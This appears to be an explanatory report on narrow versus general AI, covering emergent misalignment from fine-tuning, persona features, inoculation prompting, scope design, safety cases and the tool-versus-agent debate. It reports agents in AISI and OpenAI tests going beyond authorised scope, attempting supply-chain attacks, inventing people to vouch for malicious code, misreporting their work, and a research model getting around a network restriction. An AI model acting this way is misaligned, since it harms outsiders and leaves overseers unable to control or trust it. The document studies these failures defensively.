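A developer could cause emergent misalignment by accident. Wang and colleagues found mild misalignment when 25% of the health answers in the training data were subtly wrong, although with code it took 75%. Data written by people can have a similar effect. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained models on answers to chemistry questions from a public website. The most upvoted answers caused some misalignment, and the most downvoted caused more. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own records should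 therefore compare it with the original model on questions that have nothing to do with the pharmacy.

### Why training finds the broad change

It would seem simpler for a model to learn "write insecure code" than "behave badly everywhere". A toy calculation shows why training might still favour the broader change. Suppose a network's tendency to do harm is *a* + *b* when a request concerns code and *a* otherwise, and both numbers start at 0. The training data contains only code and pushes the total towards 1. Since *a* and *b* affect the result equally, training raises both equally and stops at

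*a* = *b* = 0.5

The network is now half as harmful on every other subject as it is on code. A purely narrow solution, with *a* = 0 and *b* = 1, would fit the data just as well, but its squared changes would sum to 1² = 1, compared with 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 for the broad solution. Real networks are far more complicated, but Kaczér and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Soligo and colleagues with a similar result. It found that a model can become generally misaligned with a smaller change to its parameters than it needs to become misaligned in only one area, and that the general solution is more stable.

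Wang and colleagues looked for the shared part inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into separate features, in this case 2.1 million. They picked 1,000 features that had become more active after fine-tuning, then strengthened each one to see its effect. The feature with the strongest effect responded to quotations from morally questionable characters and to prompts that tell a model to play a character who ignores its rules. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions.

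This suggests that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character, including villains, from the text it first trains on. Making a villain more prominent is one way to make insecure code more likely, but it also makes other bad behavior more likely. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four openly available models. Strengthening a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. When the researchers searched a million web documents for text linked to these features, they found recurring stories about villains and domination.

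A more direct test blocks the persona during fine-tuning. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) did this by removing a small set of directions from the model's internal activity throughout the process. Broad misalignment fell to 0%, but stayed at 27.5% when the same number of random directions was removed instead. The persona directions partly overlapped with one linked to ordinary assistant behaviour, but repeating the test without the overlap gave the same result.

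Another explanation is that fine-tuning makes a model forget its safety training. This fits the finding that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken safety too. But forgetting how to refuse can't be the whole cause, because Wang and colleagues found that a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests became about as misaligned as the ordinary version.

Zhang and colleagues tried to find a narrower solution by varying how fast the model learned at different stages of training. None of their runs had clearly better broad alignment while fitting the training data equally well. They tested one model and one set of financial advice, so other methods might still work.

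Some researchers question how stable the effect is. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that it was very sensitive to minor features of the training data. A few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, but this was largely because the good and bad answers differed in length. When the lengths were similar, the same models could become misaligned and realigned repeatedly. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) calls the cause of the broad effect an open question. It also describes work in which scores for the same answers changed substantially depending on the grader or the cut-off, and the usual score didn't distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability. A tester should therefore run the same grader on the original model and on a version fine-tuned on harmless data, and measure ability separately.

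### Remedies and their costs

Kaczér and colleagues looked for ways to prevent broad misalignment during fine-tuning while still letting the model learn the task it was being trained on. The table gives the share of misaligned answers from Qwen2.5-7B on general questions. Each figure comes from a single run.

| Remedy | Insecure code | Bad legal advice | Bad medical advice | Bad security advice | Main drawback |
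|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0% | 25.3% | 19.8% | 26.3% | |
| Penalty for differing from the original model | 0.4% | 2.2% | 1.6% | 2.0% | Can block unfamiliar tasks |
| Adding an "evil" direction during training | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.2% | 1.8% | Failed with reinforcement learning |
| Telling the model to be evil during training | 1.9% | 16.5% | 9.8% | 17.9% | Weak in this small model |
| Mixing in random safe examples | 0.6% | 2.3% | 4.4% | 1.4% | More incoherent answers on two datasets |
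| Mixing in selected safe examples | 0.3% | 0.8% | 1.5% | 1.3% | Someone has to score the examples first |

The penalty compares the probabilities that the new and original models give to each possible next token. Training then reduces

prediction loss + *λ* × difference from the original model

where *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. This stops the model from drifting, but also from learning anything that contradicts its old habits. The researchers tested this with algebra in which the symbols had swapped meanings, so that a plus sign might mean multiply. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy on the three harder levels, while the model with the penalty stayed at 0% or 1%. It did learn to answer questions in Faroese, so the penalty may do little harm on more realistic tasks.

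Developers can prevent training from making a network "evil" by adding an "evil" direction to its activity during training and removing it afterwards. Adding the direction removes the pressure from the data to create that tendency. In a reinforcement learning test on maths, however, ordinary training raised accuracy from 66% to 91%, while training with a strong "evil" direction lowered it to 38%.

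Mixing in safe examples worked best overall. The researchers scored each candidate example by how much harder it was for misaligned models to predict than for an aligned one:

score = (misaligned models' loss − aligned model's loss) / aligned model's loss

Ignoring a small constant, a score of 0.5 means the misaligned models' loss was 50% higher. The researchers chose examples with high scores and excluded refusals, which had made the model's answers to ordinary questions less coherent. The chosen examples were equal to only 5% of the fine-tuning set in size, and the model still learned the narrow behaviour.

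Developers can also try to repair a misaligned model. Wang and colleagues nearly eliminated misalignment in a model trained on insecure code by then training it on fewer than 150 examples of secure code. Correct health advice worked almost as well, leaving 0.5% misaligned answers, but the model remained more likely to write insecure code. On a broader set of tests, some bad behaviours hadn't returned to their original levels by the end of the repair. Given the effect of answer length in *An Emergent Mirage*, developers need to check that the good examples in a quick repair aren't working for some superficial reason.

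### Misbehaviour that needs a cue

A repaired model can pass the usual tests and still misbehave when a prompt resembles its old training data. Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for poisoned fish dishes and the rest harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When the researchers changed "I feel bored on a road trip" to "I feel bored on a fishing trip", 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, and some showed kinds of bad behaviour that weren't in the recipes.

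They found the same pattern with insecure code. GPT-4o trained on a mix of 90% insecure code and 10% harmless chat gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions, but the rate rose to 25% when the researchers asked for answers formatted as Python code. For GPT-4.1, the rate rose from below 2.1% to 43.3%. Another GPT-4o model, trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 good conversations, gave far fewer misaligned answers, but the Python format still raised its rate about tenfold, to 0.41%.

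The control with a teaching purpose also turned out to cause some misalignment. GPT-4.1 models trained on it behaved well on standard questions, but 7.1% of their answers were misaligned when a prompt said that the user was preparing materials for a class. GPT-4o showed almost no misalignment of this kind.

Inoculation prompting, or telling a model to misbehave during training, can create new cues for misalignment. The method is meant to limit changes to the model's general character by giving it an instruction that already accounts for the bad behaviour. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found that the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" reduced emergent misalignment in three settings while the model still learned the narrow behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues inoculated GPT-4.1 this way and then gave it harmless instructions, such as to be direct and honest. Some of these instructions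 brought the misalignment back, though they did not cause it in the original model.

In another test, researchers trained models on facts that matched Hitler's biography, then asked the models their names in a format taken from that training. Without inoculation, the models called themselves Hitler 31% of the time. Inoculating them with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training mostly stopped this. But repeating the instruction after training raised the rate to nearly 100%, and an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters also often made the models call themselves Hitler. Results varied widely between training runs. A different inoculation prompt worked better, and only instructions very close to it restored the persona.

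After inoculation training on its own answers, GPT-4.1 misbehaved in about 12% of answers when given the exact inoculation prompt, compared with about 22% after training on another model's answers. This matters because Anthropic has used inoculation to train its own models, probably on answers those models wrote. Inoculating earlier in training doesn't solve the problem either. One such method, in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), reduced misalignment outside the training subject from 41% to 17%, about the same as ordinary inoculation.

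To find this kind of failure, a tester has to know what the model trained on and write prompts that resemble it. For a model trained on suppliers' letters, that means asking unrelated questions in the form of a letter, an invoice or an order sheet. Measuring the model's internal states can help the tester choose prompts. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that a prompt was more likely to bring back suppressed behaviour if it put the model in an internal state similar to the one the inoculation prompt had produced. Similarity between internal states predicted a prompt's effect better than similarity in wording.

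Internal measurements might also give an early warning. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, before the model misbehaved in any test. But the researchers already knew what misbehaviour they were looking for, and they didn't show that the same method would find misbehaviour nobody had thought of.

### Agents that go beyond their task

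A model can also exceed its limits without harmful fine-tuning. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was running a cybersecurity exercise with AI agents, models that carry out many steps on their own. Each agent had to break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of data. On 28 July 2026, during the exercise, security staff noticed data leaving one of the test systems.

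According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, the agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. Five other models took none in the remaining 44 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. A human maintainer refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said harm was narrowly avoided in several cases.

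The test conditions made such behaviour more likely. AISI had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters for dangerous cyber activity. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task look impossible to solve within its intended scope. The programmer Simon Willison found the outcome "entirely unsurprising" given the open internet and the missing filters. Those conditions explain how the agents could reach outsiders, but not fully why an agent tried to deceive them. Some agents went out of scope even when they had correct instructions for solving the task. AISI couldn't tell how far the agents understood that the outsiders were real people.

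AISI tested GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, in simulations before its public release and published the results on 28 September. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software it relies on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 never did, although AISI gave GPT-5.5 fewer tests. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that Astra continued in some runs even after AISI told it that anything not listed as in scope was outside the authorised environment. Sometimes Astra reasoned that an action was out of scope but took it anyway, because it considered the action harmless or because nobody had explicitly forbidden it.

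These attacks hurt nobody because the targets were simulated. OpenAI's standard safeguards were off, and Astra may have behaved differently because it suspected it was in a simulation. AISI still counted the attacks as failures to follow instructions. The explicit limit makes this result harder to dismiss than the July incident, when nobody had told the agents how they were allowed to use the internet.

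OpenAI's own tests ranked the two models the other way round. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, compared with 0% for Astra. In its safety report on Astra, OpenAI also says the model is better at staying within its authorised scope, and describes a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. In a separate summary, OpenAI says Astra is much less likely than Sol to make unauthorised transactions or lose data in realistic browsing and office work.

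Both sets of results could be right, because a model may respect limits in everyday work and break them in a difficult hacking exercise. So a developer who claims that a model stays in scope needs to specify the kind of task, its difficulty and which safeguards were on. The hospital would learn little about letter-reading from either hacking test, but it has good reason to test what its model does when the job is impossible, such as when a letter contains no delivery date.

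OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within scope and authorisation. It also fell short in telling users accurately what it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model sometimes continued without asking permission and used external tools when this was unsafe.

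Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that GPT-6.1 Astra was less prone to "model laziness", or stopping before a task was complete. This improvement may be related to the model becoming worse at respecting limits, which OpenAI planned to investigate. Jain said it was difficult to build a model that pushes through obstacles but stays within its permitted scope. AISI also listed persistence among the causes of the July incident.

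A week before the decision became public, a different OpenAI research model got around a network restriction during training and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the training run did not stop until about two and a half hours later.

### Writing down where a task ends

Testers can't count violations until someone defines the authorised scope, meaning the actions, systems and resources that a user or developer permits for a task. According to OpenAI (2026), AISI set the scope for the July exercise in a prompt that identified the simulated networks agents could attack and named several systems that were out of scope. AISI intended everything beyond the simulated networks to be off limits, but didn't explicitly tell the agents what they could do with their internet access.

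That left room for two readings: an agent may do only what the instructions permit, or it may do anything they don't forbid. An agent needs some freedom under either reading, because no prompt lists every file it may open or every tool it may download. But only the first requires it to ask before contacting a stranger. Astra was using the second reading when it justified an action by saying that nobody had forbidden it, even though AISI had explicitly stated the first in some tests.

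Under developers' published rules of behaviour, a model given unclear instructions should usually go ahead and state its assumptions. This works well for a question about cough syrup, where a wrong guess is easy to correct. It works less well for deciding what a task permits, because the rule makes an exception for harmful guesses, and the model itself must judge whether going further would do harm. An agent that wrongly considers an action harmless could follow the rule and still exceed its authority.

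A written scope for the pharmacy's letter-reading model could avoid this by giving a default for anything it doesn't mention:

> Read the letters in this folder and record the delivery date from each. You may open the folder and write to the date column of the order sheet. Don't use any other file, account, website or tool. If a letter has no clear date, write "unclear" and go on to the next. Stop after the last letter.

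The "unclear" option gives the model an acceptable way to finish when it can't find a date, so it has less reason to look elsewhere. Testers can check this by including letters with no date, letters with instructions to log in to a website, and letters with a claim that the hospital has approved an exception. The model passes only if it stays within the folder and the date column each time. Its own summary isn't enough evidence, given GPT-6.1 Astra's problems with reporting, so the hospital would need an independent record of which files the model opened.

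### What a safety case can claim

Developers in aviation and nuclear power put evidence of this kind into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to AI. A claim is a true-or-false statement about the system, evidence supplies the facts, and an argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. The paper divides claims into three overlapping types: assertion-based, constraint-based and capability-based.

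For the hospital, "the dates it records are accurate enough for ordering" would be an assertion, "it writes only to the date column" would be a constraint, and "it can't help anyone design a virus" would be a claim about capability. A vendor who calls the model narrow could mean any of these. Each of the four ways to limit a system also needs its own evidence.

| Limit | Example of a claim | Evidence it needs | What would disprove it |
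|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | It stops when the task is done or impossible | Runs with easy, hard and impossible tasks, long enough to see it stop | It keeps working or finds an unapproved route |
| Learned values | It judges cases in its domain as staff would | Staff judgements on new cases, including rare ones | It favours results that staff reject |
| Abilities | It lacks a skill even when experts try to bring it out | Strong prompts, suitable tools and further training | One expert succeeds within the agreed effort |
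| Permissions | It can't reach a given account or network | Attempts to reach it from inside the system, and a check of the settings | One working route |

Claims that a system lacks an ability need the most demanding tests, because a model can fail an exam and still have the skill. After a model has been made to unlearn a subject, a little further training often restores its knowledge. A tester should therefore state how much retraining the claim covers, such as 10,000 steps on a certain amount of text. A model that withstands that much might still relearn the subject from ten times the data.

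Permissions are easier to test, but the tester has to attempt what the system is supposed to be unable to do. OpenAI describes another incident from July, at a testing company called Irregular. Irregular's agents were instructed to attack a fictional website and told that they had no internet access. A configuration mistake had left them connected, and the fictional site happened to have the same name as a real one. A model broke into the real site, apparently mistaking it for part of the exercise. Trying to open any outside website from the test machine would have revealed the problem. A test of obedience wouldn't have, because the model may have followed its instructions as it understood them.

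A safety case can also go out of date. Lee and colleagues point out that many organisations build on models that another company maintains and may change without notice. If the vendor updates the letter-reading model in March, the hospital's January tests were run on a model it no longer uses. The hospital could ask the vendor to keep the old version available until hospital staff have repeated the tests on the new one.

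AISI responded to the July incident by relying less on how agents behave. It now requires a specific justification for internet access and is adding monitoring that can block out-of-scope actions during a run. AISI also says testers should assume a capable model may try to exceed its limits, so that containment doesn't depend on the model's restraint.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose the hospital runs its letter-reading model 300 times and never sees it leave its scope. If each run has the same probability *p* of a violation, and the runs are independent, the chance of a clean record is

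(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰

A model that breaks its limits in 1% of runs has about a 4.9% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of completing 300 runs without a failure. Statisticians conventionally rule out a failure rate only if it would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time, so 300 clean runs can rule out rates above about 1%, but not lower ones. For large tests, dividing 3 by the number of clean runs gives nearly the same limit.

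| Clean runs | Highest failure rate still compatible with them |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The model's true violation rate could be zero. But if it were 1% and the hospital used the model once a week, the chance of at least one violation in a year would be 1 − 0.99⁵², or about 41%. The hospital might accept that risk if a violation meant a wrongly edited spreadsheet, but not if it involved a purchasing account. If the hospital had seen one violation in the 300 runs, the upper limit on the violation rate would rise from 1% to about 1.6%.

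The same arithmetic helps interpret AISI's comparison of models. A model with Astra's rate of 29.2% would have a clean record in ten runs only about 3% of the time, so ten runs would very probably reveal the behavior. A model with GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of 6.3% would have a clean record in 20 runs about 27% of the time. A zero from a small test, like GPT-5.5's, is therefore weak evidence that a model never does this.

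The calculation also assumes that one run can't affect another. In AISI's July exercise, an agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. Ten runs with violations in such a test aren't ten separate pieces of evidence. Testers can keep runs independent by resetting everything between them and blocking shared channels. Even then, running one prompt 300 times only measures how the model responds to that prompt.

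Real use may also include cases that the test rarely covers. Suppose that one letter in 500 mentions a product recall, and that the invented hospital's model leaves its scope in a tenth of those cases and in no others. Its overall failure rate is one in 5,000, so 300 letters chosen at random have only a 6% chance of exposing the fault. A tester who suspects that recalls are a problem and uses 30 recall letters has a 96% chance. Testers still need random letters to estimate how often the model fails in ordinary use, but letters chosen to cause trouble are better for finding out how it fails.

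Showing that a failure is very rare by testing alone takes many runs. To show that the model sends an unauthorised email in fewer than one in 10,000 runs, the hospital would need about 30,000 runs without one, and would have to repeat them after each update. Alternatively, it could give the model no email account or network connection, and check after each update that neither has been added.

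## What narrowness costs in usefulness

A letter-reading model with no email account can't send an unauthorised email, but it also can't email a supplier to find out why a delivery is late, so a member of staff has to. Limits like this can make a system less useful in four ways.

| Cost | Example from the invented pharmacy | What makes it larger |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks the system can't do | Nobody negotiates prices unless a pharmacist finds the time | A job that keeps changing |
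| Worse results on tasks it can do | The forecast ignores news of a flu outbreak | A need for outside knowledge |
| Staff time spent directing it | A pharmacist checks 30 orders and types in delivery dates | Frequent or urgent decisions |
| Separate development for each use | A demand forecaster can't also plan the staff rota | Many small, different jobs |

A narrow system may produce worse results, but some specialised systems outperform general ones. The hospital might also cover some of the missing tasks by adding more narrow programs.

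### A break-even calculation

Suppose the hospital is choosing between its forecasting program and a general-purpose model with email and purchasing accounts. All the figures are invented. The program costs $20,000 more to build and test, or $100 a week over 200 weeks of use. Someone also has to type in dates from a dozen letters for it, which takes half an hour a week and costs $30 at $60 an hour. Because the program doesn't use the news, another $40 of stock expires each week. It also can't negotiate discounts worth $80 a week. But the general-purpose model costs $50 more a week in fees and repeated tests.

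100 + 30 + 40 + 80 − 50 = $200 a week

For that $200, the hospital gets a system that can't misuse an email or purchasing account. Let *p* be the chance that the general-purpose model does something harmful in a given week, and *H* the average cost when it does. The narrow program is the cheaper choice if

*p* × *H* > 200

The hospital doesn't know *p*, but a clean test record sets an upper limit on it. After 300 clean runs, the limit is about 1%, and at that rate the narrow program is cheaper if a violation costs more than $20,000 on average. After 3,000, that threshold rises to $200,000.

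If a spending cap kept the purchasing account from ever losing more than $5,000, a 1% risk would cost at most $50 a week on average, and the general-purpose model would be cheaper. But a cap doesn't prevent an order that is too small, and the hospital can't treat a patient's missing insulin as an ordinary expense.

The result also depends on how long the hospital keeps the program. If it changes its stock system after 50 weeks, development costs $400 a week instead of $100, and the weekly total rises from $200 to $500.

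Development costs add up for an organisation with many jobs. Building ten programs like this one would cost $200,000 more than setting up the general-purpose model for ten jobs, if the difference per job stayed the same. The difference would probably grow, because the hospital could reuse much of its first set-up of the general-purpose model. Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, estimates that a typical applied machine-learning project involves at least fifty human choices, from the type of network to the rule for stopping training. He acknowledges that default settings and experience shorten the search. He also points out that general-purpose models still require such choices, since someone has to word the prompt and pick the documents the model will consult.

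### What Microsoft's diagnostic test compared

Suleyman's main example of domain-specific AI was Microsoft's diagnostic system, which scored about 85% against about 20% for doctors. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), which Suleyman co-authored, describes the test.

The researchers used 304 cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* between 2017 and 2025. A doctor or an AI system started with a few sentences about the patient, then asked questions and ordered tests before settling on one diagnosis. A language model with the full case file gave out each finding only on request. If the published case didn't mention a test that was ordered, this model made up a plausible result, because "not available" would have hinted that the test was unhelpful.

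Another language model graded each diagnosis from 1 to 5. A score of 4 or more counted as correct, which meant the patient's treatment would have been largely the same. The researchers also estimated the cost of each investigation from a US health system's price list, counting each visit to a doctor as $300.

| Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Average cost of the investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19.9% | $2,963 |
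| GPT-4o with a simple prompt | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 with a simple prompt | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| Microsoft's system, with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| Microsoft's system, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Microsoft's system, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

All 21 doctors were generalists, 17 of them in primary care, and the researchers told them not to use search engines, language models or other online medical sources. The published answers were online, so letting doctors search could have spoiled the test. But in ordinary practice they could have looked things up, asked a colleague or referred the patient to a specialist. The doctors spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each case, and the best of them got 41% right.

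The doctors also saw only the 56 most recent cases, while the figures for the AI systems cover all 304. This probably didn't exaggerate the gap, because the AI systems tended to do better on those 56. Most of the 56 were too recent for the models to have seen in training, so memorised answers probably don't explain the scores.

The diagnoses were graded by a language model, o3, which is a possible weakness, especially as o3 was also the model behind Microsoft's best results. Doctors at Microsoft therefore regraded 112 of the diagnoses, half made by the most accurate AI system and half by people. They disagreed with o3 on five, and thought it had been too strict on four of those.

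Nobody in the 304 cases was healthy or had a trivial complaint, so the test couldn't measure how often the system would diagnose a serious disease in someone who didn't have one. Nori and colleagues say they don't know whether the system's advantage extends to everyday medicine.

### Narrow in use, general in ability

Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, is a set of instructions that has a general-purpose model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of likely diseases, another picks the tests that would best tell them apart, and a third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. The fourth objects to expensive tests that would reveal little, and the fifth checks the panel's work. The five then agree on whether to ask a question, order tests or give a diagnosis.

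In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. With a simple prompt, o3 suspected antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and other expensive tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis after spending $3,431. The panel considered early on that the patient might have swallowed something in the hospital, asked about hand sanitiser, confirmed the answer with a blood test, and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

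Most of the system's lead over the doctors came from the general-purpose model. Plain o3 was 58.7 percentage points ahead of them, and the best version of the panel added another 6.9. A single panel improved o3's accuracy by so little that the gain could be chance. Its effect on costs was much clearer. The version with a budget spent about 70% less on each investigation than plain o3 and was slightly more accurate.

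MAI-DxO has a narrow job, but the model inside it keeps all its other abilities. Microsoft limited the system's goal, and its permissions may also be limited, depending on how a hospital installs it. MAI-DxO's score is therefore not evidence that a system with narrow abilities would do as well.

Nori and colleagues explain the result by the models' breadth. No doctor can master all of medicine, so hospitals combine generalists with specialists, whereas a large language model has some of a generalist's range and some of a specialist's depth. They suggest that it might be fairer to compare the models with a whole hospital team. If their explanation is right, a model that knew only cardiology would have done badly, because part of the difficulty was identifying which speciality the case belonged to.

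Specialised diagnostic programs for kidney disease, pathology and trauma care reached expert level decades ago, but few hospitals adopted them. Each one needed experts to supply detailed probabilities linking findings to diseases. A general-purpose model avoids that work, and running it is cheap compared with the tests it orders. MAI-DxO used about $0.15 of computing per case, so a smaller, narrower model would save almost nothing on computing.

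The panel's instructions raised accuracy by an average of 11 percentage points across models from several companies, and weaker models tended to gain the most. A hospital that wants to use a smaller model as an agent could therefore close some of the accuracy gap with larger models by giving it a well-designed procedure for one job.

### Where specialists win

Some specialised systems have done far better than the methods they replaced. *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence* (Leitão Filho, Barros Filho and colleagues, 2026) cites AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and GraphCast, which forecasts the weather. Both have well-defined inputs and outputs, and scientists can check their predictions against a measured protein or the next day's weather. Neither needs to understand free-form text such as a letter or a patient's story. However, GraphCast outperformed traditional weather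 simulations, which doesn't show that it would outperform a general-purpose AI model.

Leitão Filho and colleagues built a much smaller specialist, Mini-Enedina, a language model with 37.5 million parameters that analyses how beams bend under load. They trained it on the results of physics calculations, which contain none of the misconceptions found in ordinary text about physics. All its answers had the required structure, and it predicted each next token with near certainty. But an answer with the right structure can still contain a wrong number. The researchers describe a large general model's reliability on the same calculations as uncertain. Their results show that a tiny model can learn this job, but they don't show how much better it is than a large one.

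Similarly, Michaud and colleagues' Python results don't show whether a programmer should use a small model instead of a large general-purpose one.

Leitão Filho and colleagues propose a general reason for specialists to do better. For a computing budget *B*, they conjecture that

reliability × range of subjects ≤ *f*(*B*)

where *f*(*B*) rises with the budget. With a fixed budget, a developer who covers fewer subjects can then make the model more reliable on each one. They haven't proved this, and a related argument in the paper assumes that subjects are largely independent. If learning one subject helps with another, as in Michaud and colleagues' parity experiment, giving up the second can make the first harder.

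General-purpose models also have larger budgets, because millions of customers can share the cost, while the developer of a specialized model for beams has to recover its cost from a few engineering firms. Buyers compare the finished products, and the general model may be better because its developer spent thousands of times as much. Specialized models have the best chance on tasks where that extra spending adds little, such as those where the inputs are numbers and developers can use the laws of physics to generate unlimited correct examples. Forecasting the pharmacy's demand is closer to this kind of task than handling its suppliers' letters is, although the pharmacy's records are finite.

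### Whether people would settle for tools

A company whose system is less useful because it is narrow may lose customers to a company that doesn't limit its system this way. People have argued about this since the debate over tool AI, which is limited in what it does with its answers. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) wrote that a tool and an agent both start by calculating which action would score highest on some measure. The tool then explains that action to a person, while the agent carries it out. He thought programmers could separate the calculation from the action in nearly all software, so they could get most of the benefit of a very capable system without letting it act.

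Karnofsky anticipated the objection that a tool would need to act to collect information. He suggested giving it a fixed set of data and having it explain what other data it needed and why. Once people saw that their checks weren't catching any problems, they could let it collect certain kinds of data without approval. This would keep the risk low, but it would take staff time, which narrow systems already tend to need.

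Yudkowsky replied in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012) that most software doesn't wait for a person's approval. A car adjusts its own fuel mix, and factory robots act without first making suggestions to a worker. Programmers leave people out when their advice costs too much or adds too little. He also doubted that an explanation would always help. If a system proposed a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, its users might have to trust the claim because they couldn't check it.

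The essayist Gwern made the economic argument more fully in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. People use a map because they want to arrive, so a car that drives them there is worth more than good directions. Keeping a person in the process also limits its speed. If people take up a fraction *h* of the total time and a machine does the rest *k* times faster than before, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

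1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*) / *k*)

By Amdahl's law, if people account for half the time a task takes, even an infinitely fast machine can only double the overall speed. That limit is a severe disadvantage for a trading firm whose rivals buy and sell in microseconds, but it hardly matters to a pharmacy where a pharmacist spends an hour checking orders that are due once a week.

Human input can also become harmful as machines improve. Gwern's example is advanced chess, in which human players work with chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players who weren't grandmasters did well by choosing among moves programs suggested. From about 2007, human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square, decided more and more games. But chess has fixed rules, and the program has complete information about the board. A pharmacist may have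 knowledge that her program lacks, and her checks are worth keeping as long as that is true.

Gwern's second argument is that agents will give better answers. A system can learn more from the same effort if it chooses which data to examine, which experiment to run and when to stop. An agent can also act as a tool by only giving advice, so in principle it should never be worse than one. Gwern notes that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful.

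The diagnostic test supports part of this argument. AI systems that ordered more medical tests tended to be more accurate, and the panel did well partly because it chose its questions carefully. But a system can choose a test without having permission to carry it out. A doctor could approve each of the panel's requests, and the delay would usually be short compared with the wait for a laboratory result. In this setting, a tool can have most of the advantage Gwern attributes to agents.

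In *Tools want to become agents*, Stuart Armstrong pointed out another weakness. Suppose someone asks a tool for the best plan for using their resources. One of those resources is the tool itself, which may be more capable than anyone on their staff, so the best plan may be to let it act. The user can refuse, but would then be rejecting the highest-scoring plan.

Since 2012, AI companies have worked hard to build agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that they do so because users want agents and building them makes business sense. Yudkowsky and Soares are campaigners, but the models that OpenAI and AISI tested in 2026 support their description, since companies intended those models to write software, browse the web and do office work over many steps. General-purpose models are also easy to turn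 into agents. By one account, someone needed only a few weeks in 2020 to connect GPT-3, which just predicted text, to a computer's command line.

This supports Gwern's prediction that people would want agents, but people still use tools. Drivers use maps, and MAI-DxO only gave diagnoses. One defender of tools grants that they won't bring all the economic benefits of agents, and expects the two to specialise, with large predictive models doing most of the difficult reasoning and agents using the results. The agents might then need less intelligence, but the combined system would still be a capable agent.

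For that reason, better tools could make later agents more dangerous. *LLMs as a planning overhang* considers restricting agents while encouraging tools, but expects researchers to build agents anyway. An agent built after years of progress in tools could immediately use them to plan. The essay also raises the possibility of developing agents sooner and slowing down tools that plan. That would let people learn from less capable agents first, but it would also bring forward the systems they worry about.

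*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* acknowledges that laws, fear of rare disasters and the risk of many systems failing at once may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but the pressure to adopt them would remain. OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a company can resist this pressure at least once, even for a model that was better at finishing its work.

### The objection from weakness

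In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky raises a more serious objection to relying on narrow systems. If one developer builds a system too weak to be dangerous, another can still build a stronger one. He calls this the "safe-but-useless" trade-off. A sponge is very safe, he writes, but building one doesn't prevent a careless company from destroying the world six months later.

He argues that because computing hardware is widespread and methods keep improving, five other developers will be able to build a world-ending system about two years after the first one can. Somebody therefore has to use an early AI system to stop the rest, which he calls a "pivotal" use. People can't do this without AI, or they could do it now. A system that could do it would have to be very capable, and he thinks any system that capable could also kill everyone if its developers had made a mistake. He concludes that no system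 is both weak enough to be safe and strong enough to protect the world.

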